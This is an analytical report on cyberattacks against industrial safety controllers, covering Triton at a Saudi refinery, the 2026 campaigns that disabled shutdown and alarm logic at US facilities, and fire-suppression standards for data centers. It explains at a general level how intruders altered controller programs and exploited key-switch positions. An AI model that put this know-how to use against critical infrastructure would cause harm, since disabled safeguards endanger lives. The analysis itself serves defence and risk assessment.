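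Specialists have disagreed about whether only a government could have built Triton. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric said that the attackers had "unlimited resources". Andrea Carcano, a founder of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, argued on the news site Threatpost that any motivated hacker with some knowledge of industrial systems could build something similar. His team had bought a Triconex controller and found much of the supporting material free online. Such equipment sells for $5,000–10,000. But his team also had Triton to study, which made its task easier than the attackers'. The attackers also had to keep their access to the plant for months and adapt the malware to its particular controllers, with no obvious way to make money from it. State backing is therefore more likely, though the malware alone doesn't prove it.

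The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the group was still targeting the global energy sector. Other groups have since targeted industrial controllers, including those of water utilities, as Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes. In 2026, attackers disabled shutdown logic at facilities in the United States.

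### What the malware could do, and what let it in

According to ICS-CERT, Triton let an intruder remotely read and change a safety controller's memory and run added code on it. The intruder could then raise the pressure at which the controller closes a valve, remove the shutdown logic, or make the controller trip for no reason. The changes appeared to affect only working memory and not the permanent copy of the controller's firmware, so they would presumably not have survived a full restart.

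Triton was a means of delivering such changes. The code to alter the plant's protection would have been a separate payload, which investigators have not reported finding. Dragos pointed out that writing one would take detailed knowledge of the plant, because engineers design each safety system for its own process. For the same reason, Dragos thought the attack would be hard to repeat on a large scale, even at other plants with the same controllers.

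The first of two weaknesses the intruders depended on was a safety network they could reach from elsewhere. Many plants connect their safety and control systems because it saves wiring and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. This resembles the "integrated" arrangement the 61508 Association described. Dragos warns that anyone who breaks into the control network of such a plant can also attack the safety controllers, particularly if engineers can log in remotely. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the Saudi plant had not separated its safety network properly.

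Dragos describes a less exposed design, in which a firewall lets readings out of the safety network but blocks attempts to reprogram the controllers. Engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to change a program, which is a minor inconvenience because they seldom do it. A completely separate network is safer still, but the plant may lose access to its safety sensors' data in normal operation. Schneider Electric, drawing on an international security standard, advises always isolating the safety network.

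The other weakness was the position of the physical key switch on each controller. A controller accepts new programs when its switch is set to "program" mode but not when it is set to "run" mode. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in program mode. The switch is a strong protection because nobody can turn the key remotely, and it costs nothing extra because the controllers already had it.

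The public accounts don't explain why the keys were in that position. ICS-CERT observes that plants change over time and may have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so staff may have left the keys there for convenience or by oversight. Schneider Electric recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, and that staff remove the key and lock it away.

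The key protects a controller only if it is in run mode before an intruder installs Triton. ICS-CERT found that once Triton was on a controller, an intruder could use the malware whatever the key's position. Turning the key back to run mode after the June shutdown would have protected clean controllers, but it would not have kept the intruders out of infected ones.

Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but Schneider Electric's own investigation later found that the malware had used a previously unknown flaw in an older controller model. The later finding is more reliable because Dragos had not received all of the malware's files when it wrote its report. Even so, the intruders could not have loaded the malware if the controller's key had been in run mode.

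### Why the plant shut down safely

Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports FireEye's finding that the controllers shut down the process in August after a check comparing the program code on their redundant processors failed. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the first alarm occurred in a main processor for the burner management system. The controllers worked as designed and put the plant into a safe state.

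The reason the check failed is less clear. Carcano suggests that installing the malware may have disturbed a processor, or that the intruders may then have run a payload with a programming error that crashed it. He considers a payload error one of the more likely explanations. The Justice Department says only that deploying the malware "caused a fault".

Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*, which mostly gives Schneider Electric's side, presents the shutdown as evidence that the controller worked. It did work, and without the fail-safe design the plant could have kept running with damaged protection. But the comparison between redundant processors is meant mainly to catch random faults, and it exposed Triton because the malware, or something the intruders ran with it, contained a mistake. ICS-CERT saw no reason to assume that the malware's creators had left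 their errors uncorrected since then.

The intruders seem to have improved between the June and August attempts. The first version caused a shutdown within minutes, while the second had time to spread to several controllers. Carcano's team later showed in a laboratory that the method could succeed. Their Triconex controller supervised a compressor that repeatedly inflated and deflated a balloon, and they used Triton's capabilities to change the controller's behavior until the balloon burst. The test shows that the controller's internal checks can't be relied on to stop a competent intruder. It doesn't show that the attackers could have blown up a refinery, because a balloon is much simpler than a furnace and has no relief valve.

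### Disputed intent

Investigators have no payload to examine, so they have had to infer the attackers' purpose from the malware's design and the intruders' behavior.

The simplest theory is that the attackers wanted to stop the refinery, since that is what happened. Dragos considered a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system because it requires the least knowledge of the plant. An intruder can trip the controllers directly or make a noticeable change, and the operator may then stop production to find out what is wrong.

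This theory fits the events at Petro Rabigh poorly. An article from the security training organization SANS argues that an attacker who only wanted a shutdown would have chosen the ordinary control system, which is easier to reach and offers more ways to stop a process. The June trip had already stopped production, yet the intruders returned with a revised version and tried to remove the evidence once investigators were on site. E&E News' sources believed the August trip was unintended and the group had wanted to keep its access until the right moment. FireEye judged with "moderate confidence" that the attackers had accidentally shut down the plant while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

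Prosecutors say the conspirators designed Triton to disable the safety systems while everything appeared normal, which would have allowed them to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. According to Dark Reading, the indictment also alleges that they had learned enough about the plant's shutdown procedures to cause a catastrophic failure.

Dragos' 2017 report gives reasons to doubt that the intruders were close to causing damage. An attacker would need to know exactly where removing a safeguard would let the process run out of control with no mechanical device to stop it. Dragos thought network espionage alone probably could not provide that knowledge. The intruders studied the plant's historical data, and Idaho National Laboratory cites a Dragos assessment that the way they targeted the six controllers could have led to major damage and deaths. Neither point shows that they had a workable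 plan.

They would probably also have needed a second tool. SANS calls the denial of a safety shutdown a "supporting attack", which does harm when combined with another attack that makes the process dangerous. SANS asked where Triton's counterpart for the control system was, and suggested that the Saudi plant may have been a place to test one or both tools. No such counterpart has become public. However, E&E News reported that the intruders had broken into the control system as well as the safety system, so they may have had enough access to upset the process without special malware. They could also have waited for a dangerous condition to arise by chance.

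The failure to find a payload is weak evidence that none existed. The intruders deleted files in August, and if Carcano's explanation of the crash is right, they may have been running a payload when the plant tripped. But they also may not have written one yet.

The attackers were probably still developing a way to disable the plant's protection and had not yet used it for its final purpose. That purpose could have been to cause damage in Saudi Arabia, prepare for a later conflict, or practice for another target. The alleged interest in US refineries in 2018 gives some support to the practice explanation. So does the choice of victim, since relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and a Moscow analyst told E&E News that an attack ordered by the Kremlin would be "quite strange". The public evidence for the prosecutors' claim about Triton's purpose is stronger than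 the evidence for the charge that Gladkikh attempted to damage this refinery.

### Disabling a protection and tripping it

The dispute over intent depends on a practical difference between disabling a protection and causing a false trip. Disabling a protection does no harm by itself. ICS-CERT notes in relation to Triton that a safety system does not run the process, so a process that is working properly keeps working when its safety system is weakened. Harm requires a second, dangerous condition, such as a rise in pressure or the loss of a flame. A false trip takes effect immediately because the controller itself closes the valves or cuts the power.

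For a protection that stays off for a limited time, the chance of harm is roughly

chance of harm ≈ r × t × p

where r is how often the dangerous condition arises, t is how long the protection stays off, and p is the chance that the remaining safeguards also fail. Suppose that a dangerous condition arises once in ten years on average, and that a relief valve fails to contain one such event in 100. The numbers are only an illustration and do not describe Petro Rabigh, although 63 days is the time between the June and August shutdowns.

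| Time without the protection | Chance that the dangerous condition arises | Chance that the relief valve also fails |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 63 days | 1.7% | 0.017% |
| One year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Any period, if the attacker also causes the condition | 100% | 1% |

An attacker who only disables the protection would therefore probably have to wait years for a dangerous condition to occur. One who can also create that condition does not have to wait, which is why SANS expected Triton to have a counterpart. The last column explains why Jeffries and colleagues recommend safeguards that don't depend on software, such as relief valves, spill dikes, and safety logic built from relays. These safeguards may also allow a plant to keep running while its staff restore the safety controllers.

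False trips are also easier for staff to notice than disabled protections. A trip stops production, so everyone at the plant knows something has happened, even if they misjudge the cause, whereas a disabled protection can go unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. At Petro Rabigh, the false trips eventually exposed the intruders. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 earlier signs of the attack that monitoring might have revealed, and judged that staff had a better than usual chance of noticing 14 of them. The laboratory estimates that if staff had noticed those signs, they could have understood the attack in less than ten days.

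Discovering that someone has disabled a protection can also cause a long outage, because a responsible operator will not run a hazardous process with safety controllers it can't trust. Gutmanis said his team could no longer trust the integrity of the plant's systems. The controllers quickly stopped the process on 4 August, but the plant stayed down for ten days while investigators worked out what had happened and engineers prepared a restart.

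The same difference applies to fire suppression. Disabling a releasing panel does no harm unless a fire starts, which is rare in a data center, but a false release or false alarm could affect working equipment within seconds or minutes.

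## The 2026 attacks that disabled shutdown and alarm logic in US facilities

In 2026, hackers whom the US government links to Iran changed the programs of industrial controllers at facilities across the United States. Some of the changes disabled the logic that shuts equipment down or sounds an alarm when a process becomes dangerous. The hackers also falsified the readings on operators' screens. They targeted ordinary programmable logic controllers (PLCs) connected to the internet, not separate safety controllers like those at Petro Rabigh.

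### The joint advisory of April and July

The main public account is a joint advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Six agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on 7 April. They updated it on 22 July, when the Treasury joined them.

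The agencies blame a group of "Iranian-affiliated" hackers and believe it wants to cause disruption in the United States. They think Iranian attacks have escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. They mention similar earlier attacks by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but do not say that the same group is behind the new ones. They also do not explain how they traced the new attacks to Iran.

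The victims were in three sectors: energy, water and wastewater, and government services and facilities, which includes municipalities. The hackers had been disrupting PLCs in these sectors since at least March. In a few cases, victims lost money or had their operations disrupted.

In the April version, the FBI and its partners reported that the hackers had copied project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and had falsified data on operators' screens. By the July version, the agencies had also found that the hackers were changing and deleting parts of the programs. These changes "disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to its operators. The confirmed targets, which had included only Rockwell Automation controllers, now also included models from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

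False readings make a disabled shutdown more dangerous. If a pump no longer stops automatically when a tank is full, an operator can still stop it by hand, but has no reason to if the screen shows a normal level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the example of a water utility whose staff might not detect dangerous levels of chemicals.

Suppose operators who receive an alarm correct nine out of ten dangerous conditions, and automatic shutdown stops 99% of the rest. Only one condition in 1,000 gets past both. If an intruder disables the alarm and the shutdown and falsifies the operators' screen, every dangerous condition continues until a mechanical safeguard or someone on site stops it. Even without an attack, more than one in 1,000 would get through if both safeguards depended on the same controller.

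The agencies do not say how many victims lost their shutdown or alarm logic, how long it was disabled, or whether any equipment became unsafe. The advisory is therefore good evidence that the hackers disabled protections, but not that this harmed anyone.

### The program that kept working

At one US victim, the FBI saw the hackers load an altered project file onto a PLC. The file kept the existing logic for "downstream function", so the equipment the PLC controlled presumably continued to run. But it added new logic that overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

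In a press release the same day, CISA (2026) described the hackers more mildly as "attempting to download malicious project files". The advisory is the better source on this point because it reports that the file was loaded and describes an analysis of its contents.

Staff would probably notice a deleted program quickly, because the equipment would stop or behave strangely. An altered program that still does its job may go unnoticed until the process reaches a limit that the controller no longer enforces. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the program on each PLC with a known good copy. That comparison should include reusable blocks of code, because the hackers had modified some of them and a reviewer who reads only the main program could miss the changes. Backups need checking too, since a copy made after the intrusion would restore the malicious logic.

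### From defaced screens to safety controls

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens' product security team and published its own account on 30 November 2026. The account attributes the attacks to the group CyberAv3ngers and describes targets in the United Kingdom as well as the United States.

CyberAv3ngers first drew wide attention in November 2023, when it broke into Israeli-made controllers used by water utilities and other industries. According to an earlier FBI advisory, it left an image on their screens with text that began "You have been hacked, down with Israel". The attacks compromised at least 75 devices. Unit 42 describes a shift from this kind of defacement to manipulating safety controls.

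That description is broadly right, but the 2023 attackers also changed control logic. In their July update, the agencies added that those attackers had replaced the controllers' valid programs with their own. The concealment does seem new in 2026, since a controller that keeps its process running does not look compromised, unlike one that displays a political message.

IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of Unit 42's research, notes that Unit 42 cites CISA for the finding that the hackers disabled safety logic. Unit 42's report does not independently confirm it. Unit 42's own evidence mainly concerns the hackers' preparations. Over 18 months, the group built up and rotated a fleet of more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. On one day in November 2025, nine of the servers probed 16 organizations. Between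 March and June 2026, the group added support for another type of industrial system to one workstation about once a month.

All five server addresses that IntelFusions reproduces also appear in the agencies' advisory, so Unit 42 and the government are almost certainly describing the same hackers. The overlap is weaker evidence of who they are, because Unit 42 could have started from the government's list. The agencies link one of the five servers to the hackers only from July 2026, whereas Unit 42 believes they had controlled it since January 2024. If Unit 42 is right, some of the preparation began more than two years before the first disruptions that the agencies describe.

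### The July attacks on water utilities

A second wave of attacks began within days of the July update. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers changed the passwords and network settings of PLCs, so staff could not monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices.

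Neither agency said who was responsible. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. The timing and choice of targets fit that suspicion, but the methods mostly differed from those of the Iranian-affiliated group. That group had concealed some of its changes, whereas staff notice a lockout almost at once, much as they notice a false trip.

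At least one utility found altered programs after noticing discrepancies at several of its sites. Such changes may have been rare in this wave of attacks, or other victims may not have compared their programs with trusted copies.

The reported totals mostly count targets. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reported for NPR that more than 30 water systems in Minnesota were targeted, including Plymouth's. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* gives the national figure for July. The security company LevelBlue notes that not every compromise interrupted service.

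Contractors may have made the attacks easier to repeat. The FBI noted that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties, so a method that worked at one utility could work at others. CISA warned that even well-run utilities might have undocumented cellular modems installed by a supplier, so an operator could believe that its controllers are offline when they are not.

None of the publicly named victims of these attacks was a data center. The named victims include Plymouth and Braham, Minnesota, where the attackers targeted water systems. The joint advisory names no victims. Its category of government facilities is broad enough to include a data center, but there is no evidence that it does.

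The closest reported attacks involve refrigeration. *US agencies warn of refrigeration hacks amid suspected attacks on military bases* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that hackers were targeting temperature controls worldwide. Officials suspected that hackers linked to Iran had caused freezer failures at commissaries, the grocery stores on US military bases. Data centers also depend on cooling controls, although a grocery freezer is much simpler than a server cooling plant.

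### What AI contributed

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on a widely used family of Siemens controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), does not attribute the activity to any country. Present evidence does not justify treating it as part of the Iranian-affiliated campaign, even though both involved Siemens equipment.

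The attackers used AI to generate attack scripts from public information about the controllers and to revise those scripts quickly as they tested them against particular controller models. The finished scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program, and they resembled legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for this work.

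The attackers' other methods were conventional. They found exposed controllers through existing internet scanning services, built their scripts on a publicly available software library, and relied on known vulnerabilities and default or weak login settings. The agencies do not describe AI discovering a new vulnerability, choosing a target or conducting an attack by itself.

Writing the software was still an important contribution. Few programmers know how industrial controllers communicate, and that shortage has probably protected many badly secured sites. AI supplies part of that expertise, which strengthens Carcano's argument that building something like Triton does not take a government. However, "dramatically" is a judgment, since the agencies do not quantify the savings in time or skill.

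The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, and they report no damage. The attackers wrote data to some controllers, possibly to test what they could do. The sectors they targeted most were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies warned that a later attack could manipulate interlocks or emergency shutdown systems. In November, IntelFusions reported that Iranian hackers who target industrial systems had also added AI to their methods.

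### How the campaign compares with Triton

The Iranian-affiliated hackers needed much less skill to reach their targets than the intruders at Petro Rabigh did.

| | Triton, 2017 | Iranian-affiliated campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Separate safety controllers at one refinery | Ordinary PLCs at facilities in several sectors |
| Route | Office network, then an engineering workstation | Direct connection over the internet |
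| Software | Custom malware that used an unknown flaw | Manufacturers' own programming software |
| Known effect on protection | Malware installed, but no altered safety logic found | Shutdown and alarm logic disabled |
| Known effect on operations | Two shutdowns of the refinery | Disruption and financial loss at some victims |

In 2026, the hackers could connect to a badly configured PLC much as its engineer would, without first going through an office network. The agencies stress that the advisory does not concern a new vulnerability in the products. IntelFusions adds that such connections could look like authorized engineering work, which makes them harder to detect than unfamiliar malware.

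The 2026 campaign went further than Triton in that the file the FBI describes altered a facility's protection, although on a less protected type of controller. Investigators never reported finding a payload for Triton. The file's author still had to work out which instructions kept the process safe. A stolen project file supplies some of the plant knowledge needed for this, because it contains the program the attacker wants to change.

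The type of controller also affects what an intruder can do next. Triton's users would probably have needed a second tool to make the process dangerous. At the victim the FBI describes, a single PLC apparently both ran equipment and enforced its safe limits, which the 61508 Association calls a "common" system. An intruder there could remove a limit and then push the process past it from the same controller. The agencies report no case of this. The worst outcome at a typical water pumping station would also be far less severe than a refinery explosion.

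Separate safety controllers would make such an attack harder, but only if intruders cannot reach them too. Some of the Siemens models that attackers targeted in August are safety-rated. Connecting a safety-rated controller to the internet would lose much of its benefit.

The agencies tell operators to keep a PLC's physical mode switch, if it has one, in the "run" position. This is one of the simplest defenses, and it is the same as in 2017. In July the agencies added that staff should check the program first, because the switch locks in whatever is already on the controller.

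### How often operators have incidents and how soon they notice

The training organization SANS surveyed 696 practitioners about operational technology in 2026, and 34% reported at least one cyber incident affecting industrial systems in the previous 12 months (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The figure was 22% a year earlier (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Zorz describes the increase as 1.7 times, but the two percentages imply about 1.5.

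Detection became slower, with organizations catching 41% of incidents within 24 hours, compared with more than half in both 2024 and 2025. A random sample of 237 respondents (about 34% of 696) would have a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so the decline is probably too large to be chance alone. It may partly reflect a change in the kind of incident, since the share of respondents reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31%, and theft that doesn't interrupt operations is harder to notice than a stopped machine.

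The survey's answers are self-reported, and people who respond to a security training organization may pay more attention to incidents than the rest of industry does. Better awareness could therefore account for some of the increase. The survey also covers incidents of every kind and does not measure how often attackers alter shutdown or alarm logic. The most common incidents were ransomware and compromised logins shared between office and industrial systems, each cited by 31%. The closest measure is the share of respondents reporting an effect on safety, which rose from 8% to 13%, but an incident can affect safety in many other ways.

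SANS also asked whether organizations could keep operating without their central control systems, as some water utilities had to do in July. Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. By contrast, every security chief who answered a separate set of questions expected operations to continue through a full compromise of the office network. SANS cautions that this group was smaller than the main sample. The security chiefs were also asked about a different failure, since a plant can lose its office network and still have working industrial controls. Muncaster describes the main sample as IT and security professionals, so some of the 40% may not have been the people who would run the plant by hand.

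## Rules and designs that limit false releases and tampering

The same safeguard can often prevent both accidents and sabotage. For example, if a technician closes a valve in the gas pipe, no gas reaches the room, whether the releasing panel has a fault or an intruder has altered its program. Standards for fire alarms, gas systems and industrial controllers describe many such safeguards. Private bodies write these standards, and operators have to follow them only where a law, permit or contract requires it.

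### The main standards and where they bind

| Standard | What it covers | Where it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NFPA 72 (2025 edition) | Fire alarms and releasing panels, including their cybersecurity | US jurisdictions that have adopted this edition |
| NFPA 75 (2024 edition) | Fire protection of computer rooms as a whole | Where a local code or a contract calls for it |
| NFPA 2001 (2025 edition) | Clean agent gas systems | Where a local code or a contract calls for it |
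| IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems in the process industries | Mainly chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, where regulators treat it as good practice |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Where a contract or another standard refers to it, as NFPA 72 does |

The 2025 edition of NFPA 72 became the association's current text on 18 September 2024, its effective date according to TheBigRedGuide. Its requirements apply once a jurisdiction adopts the edition, as Hammerberg (2025) explains in *Cybersecurity and Fire Alarms*. Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* expected the US federal government to adopt it first and some areas to take a few years. A local authority may also let designers use parts of it before adoption, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72*.

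The second draft of the code (NFPA, 2023) exempts systems that existed or were approved before the edition's effective date from new provisions, unless the code says otherwise. A hall that opened in 2022 may therefore have a networked releasing panel that does not have to meet the new cybersecurity rules.

Those rules are in Chapter 11, which was mostly a placeholder in the 2022 edition. The first draft of the new chapter, from NFPA (2022), requires a firewall or gateway on any data connection to an outside network and protection for unused data ports. It also sets a minimum security level for each connection: level 1 for detectors wired to a panel in the maker's own two-wire format, level 2 for devices that use internet protocol on a dedicated network, and level 3 for anything exposed to the internet.

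The code takes these levels from IEC 62443 or from UL 2900, a standard for the security of networked products. In IEC 62443, level 1 guards against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attackers with simple means, and level 3 against attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 guards against attackers who also have extensive resources. NFPA 72 stops at level 3, and the group behind Triton probably belongs at level 4, so a panel that meets the code may still be vulnerable to a state-backed group.

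The first draft of the chapter applies only where a law, another standard or another part of the code calls for cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to review threats at least every three months and owners to install necessary security updates at least once a year, so a known flaw could stay in a panel for more than a year. It exempts systems that have no network-capable equipment and no uploadable software configuration, which is sensible because nobody can reprogram such a panel remotely.

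NFPA 2001 covers the gas release itself. The 2025 edition has separate sections on abort switches, time delays, disconnect switches and lockout valves, according to the contents list on Standards.ie. NFPA also amended the requirement for a study of how long people need to leave the room, effective 5 May 2026 (NFPA, 2026). NFPA 75 covers the construction, detection, suppression and power supply of the whole computer room, and leaves the details of gas systems to NFPA 2001.

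IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment since its 2016 edition. The operator has to list the devices in the safety system, identify threats to them (including deliberate attacks and human error), estimate the likelihood and consequences, and decide what further protection the devices need. Most data centers fall outside this standard, but an operator could still assess its releasing panel the same way.

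Engineers usually separate networks by following IEC 62443. They group equipment with similar security needs into "zones" and allow traffic between zones only through controlled connections called "conduits". Schneider Electric's advice to isolate safety networks refers to this method. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) repeated that advice in a non-binding alert.

### Detectors, abort switches and locks

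Coincidence detection offers much less protection against tampering than against a faulty detector. The releasing panel's program checks whether two detectors have triggered, so an intruder who can change the program can also change that check.

An abort switch lets staff stop a false release, but only if someone recognizes that there is no fire and reaches the switch before the countdown ends. It is no help in a hall with no staff on site, and it does not restart fans that the alarm has already stopped.

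Technicians may trigger detectors or circuits on purpose during maintenance, so a stronger barrier is needed. A disconnect switch opens the electrical circuit between the panel and the gas valve. A lockout valve blocks the pipe, so it also works if a cylinder valve opens by mistake. NFPA 72 has long disallowed a software setting in place of a physical disconnect. This rule now also helps against intruders, because a remote user could reverse a software setting without anyone in the room noticing.

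A closed lockout valve would probably have kept the gas out of the Microsoft hall in Dublin, where the release occurred during routine maintenance. The valve might not have kept the air handlers running, because the panel could still have signaled them to stop. It would have made no difference at ING, because the bank intended to discharge the gas.

A physical lock becomes dangerous if someone forgets to remove it. Suppose a serious fire starts in a room once in 500 years, and technicians lock the gas off for 20 hours a year. The chance that a fire starts during those hours is about 1 in 220,000 a year. If they forget to reopen the valve and nobody notices for six months, the chance of a fire while the gas is off rises to 1 in 1,000. NFPA 2001 therefore calls for "supervised" valves, which cause an alert at the panel when they are not fully open, though someone still has to act on the alert.

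NFPA (2023) also requires supervised lockout valves, pneumatic alarms and pneumatic time delays in rooms where people might not get out before the gas becomes dangerous. The alarms and time delays run on gas pressure and contain no software, so nobody can shorten the countdown over a network. Most computer rooms use safer gas concentrations and don't need these devices under this rule, but a designer can still choose them.

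A hardwired release circuit connects the panel to the gas valve through its own wires. An intruder on the building's network cannot send a command straight to the valve, because the valve isn't on the network. The panel remains a weak point if it has its own network connection. Hammerberg describes the scale NFPA 72 uses to rank shared wiring and networks. At level 0, fire signals are neither separated from other data nor given priority over it. Level 1 gives them priority, level 2 separates them, and level 3 uses equipment that serves only the fire system. This scale is different from the security levels in Chapter 11, and a high level on one doesn't guarantee a high level on the other.

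Locks on the gas do not prevent a false alarm from stopping the cooling, but NFPA 2001 leaves designers some freedom to keep fans running. In 2023, an employee of Johnson Controls proposed allowing ventilation needed for business continuity to run during a release. The committee deleted the relevant paragraph as redundant, but recognized that a fully recirculating system may hold enough gas in the room without an extended discharge (NFPA, 2023). A hall that cools and recirculates its own air may therefore be able to keep its fans on, provided the designer adds enough gas to fill any ducts that stay open to the room. The standard calls for at least 85% of the design concentration to remain for ten minutes, or for as long as trained staff need to respond.

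### Separate networks and program checks

A separate safety network protects against an intruder already in the office or building network. The NFPA committee cited research by the Fire Protection Research Foundation, which concluded that if someone compromises one of several connected building systems, the owner should assume all of them are compromised, including the fire alarm.

People can undo network separation without meaning to. NFPA warns that a technician can use an adapter to connect a panel that has no networking, perhaps just to monitor it remotely. People also carry drives and laptops between separated networks. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) tells operators to scan all portable media, verify that laptops are clean before connecting them to the safety network, and never connect the engineering workstation to any other network. It also advises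 keeping the controllers in locked cabinets, which would make it harder to misuse the key switch that played a part in the Petro Rabigh attack.

Comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy can reveal changes that someone has already made, which none of these measures does. The comparison can expose any unauthorized edit, including one that an authorized engineer made by mistake. Schneider Electric offers a narrower check for operators who suspect the Triton malware, in which it analyzes data from their safety controllers for signs of it. Since February 2019, customers have needed a support contract to use this service.

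Fire alarm contractors already test panels after changing their software, but a functional test does not replace comparing the controller's program with a saved copy. The test shows that smoke at a detector still produces the right response. It may not reveal extra instructions that act only under other conditions, like those the FBI found in the altered project file in 2026. The comparison can also miss tampering, because it depends on the controller returning the program it actually runs. Keeping the saved copy offline and using a comparison tool from outside the safety network make tampering harder to hide, but not impossible.

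### The alarm link and contractors' access

A data center's fire alarm may still have one outside connection even when it is isolated from every other network. Fire codes and insurers commonly require the panel to report alarms to a monitoring station, whose staff call the fire service. In an example in NFPA 72, the gateway for this link must meet security level 3, while the detectors, sounders and panel behind it need only level 1 and so rely on the gateway for protection. Hammerberg names signals that leave the site and technicians who update the system from a laptop as the two risks that remain under the new rules.

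The link may only need to carry signals for a fire, a fault or a closed valve. A panel can send each signal by opening or closing a relay contact wired to a separate transmitter. The transmitter and the station can exchange messages to confirm that an alarm has arrived, but nothing travels back through the contacts to the panel. An intruder who took over the transmitter could send a false alarm to the station or block a real one, but neither would release gas or change the panel's program. A false alarm would bring firefighters to the building needlessly, and a blocked alarm would delay them in a real fire, so a second transmission path and regular test signals are worth having.

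Older editions of NFPA 72 described a similar device, the "barrier gateway", for connecting a fire alarm system to a building automation system. It passes information out of the alarm system but does not let a building workstation silence, reset or reprogram the alarm system. While drafting the 2025 edition, the committee noticed that this conflicted with another part of the code, which permits many of those actions remotely under certain circumstances. It therefore switched to the more general term "gateway", which in networking means a device that carries traffic both ways. As a result, a certificate of compliance with NFPA 72 does not establish that a monitoring link can only send data, and the operator has to specify and check this.

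Contractors need more access than monitoring stations do because they have to change settings. Security Business' *Fire Alarm 411* (2026), a trade column by trainer Ben Adams, advises them to keep their laptops updated, encrypt the drives and use a different passcode for every panel. Encryption matters because a stolen laptop may hold details of many customers' systems. Adams also says the code requires a committee of everyone concerned to coordinate network changes, which he considers the most complicated of the cybersecurity requirements.

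NFPA's second draft added a yearly review of everyone who holds electronic credentials for the system, and a yearly comparison of access logs with maintenance records. The explanatory notes, which are only guidance, advise owners to revoke a departing employee's access promptly and to prevent people from editing logs that record their own actions. An owner who relied on the yearly review alone would leave a departed contractor's account open for six months on average, if departures were spread evenly through the year. The attacks on water utilities in July 2026, in which several victims had similar equipment from outside suppliers, suggest that six months is too long.

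The column implies that no hack of a fire alarm has yet become public, but it reports that a major manufacturer disclosed two critical flaws in 2020 that could have given attackers full access to its systems. The flaws were apparently fixed before anyone used them. In October 2021, attackers locked the owner, installer and manufacturer out of a building automation system and disabled several hundred devices. This evidence makes the threat to releasing panels plausible, but false releases from faults and mistakes have a much longer record.

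### The cost in a real fire

Every safeguard that makes a false release less likely could also delay or prevent a necessary one. The 2024 revision of NFPA 2001 (NFPA, 2024) allows designers to omit the time delay where waiting would increase the threat to life and property. The NFPA committee said that a delay can sometimes cause "unacceptable damage to equipment or processes".

Recent fire reports seem to strengthen the case for speed. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* (October 2026) drew on the Energy Incident Register, a public list compiled from open sources. ServerNews' Russian-language *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) gives the figures as 8 incidents worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 so far in 2026.

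These numbers are a poor measure of fire risk. They combine fires with power failures, and only 52 of the register's 93 incidents since 2010 involved fire or overheating. They are also not adjusted for growth in the number of data centers or in press coverage. Soon after the first reports, the register grew to 174 incidents, but only three of the 81 additions dated from 2024 or later. The original list implied that incidents had been about five times as frequent since 2024 as in the previous 14 years, while the revised list implies they were about twice as frequent. The jump between 2024 and 2025 probably remains in the revised list, but the list is weak evidence of the true trend because better searching nearly doubled its length. ServerNews adds that Uptime Institute had reported a marked improvement in data centers' reliability over the past five years.

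The register is more useful on where incidents start, although only 40 of the original 93 reports identified the equipment responsible. Of those 40, 22 involved backup power units or battery rooms and 15 involved standby generators. Few of the known sources were in computer halls, but that might change if the sources in the other 53 reports were known.

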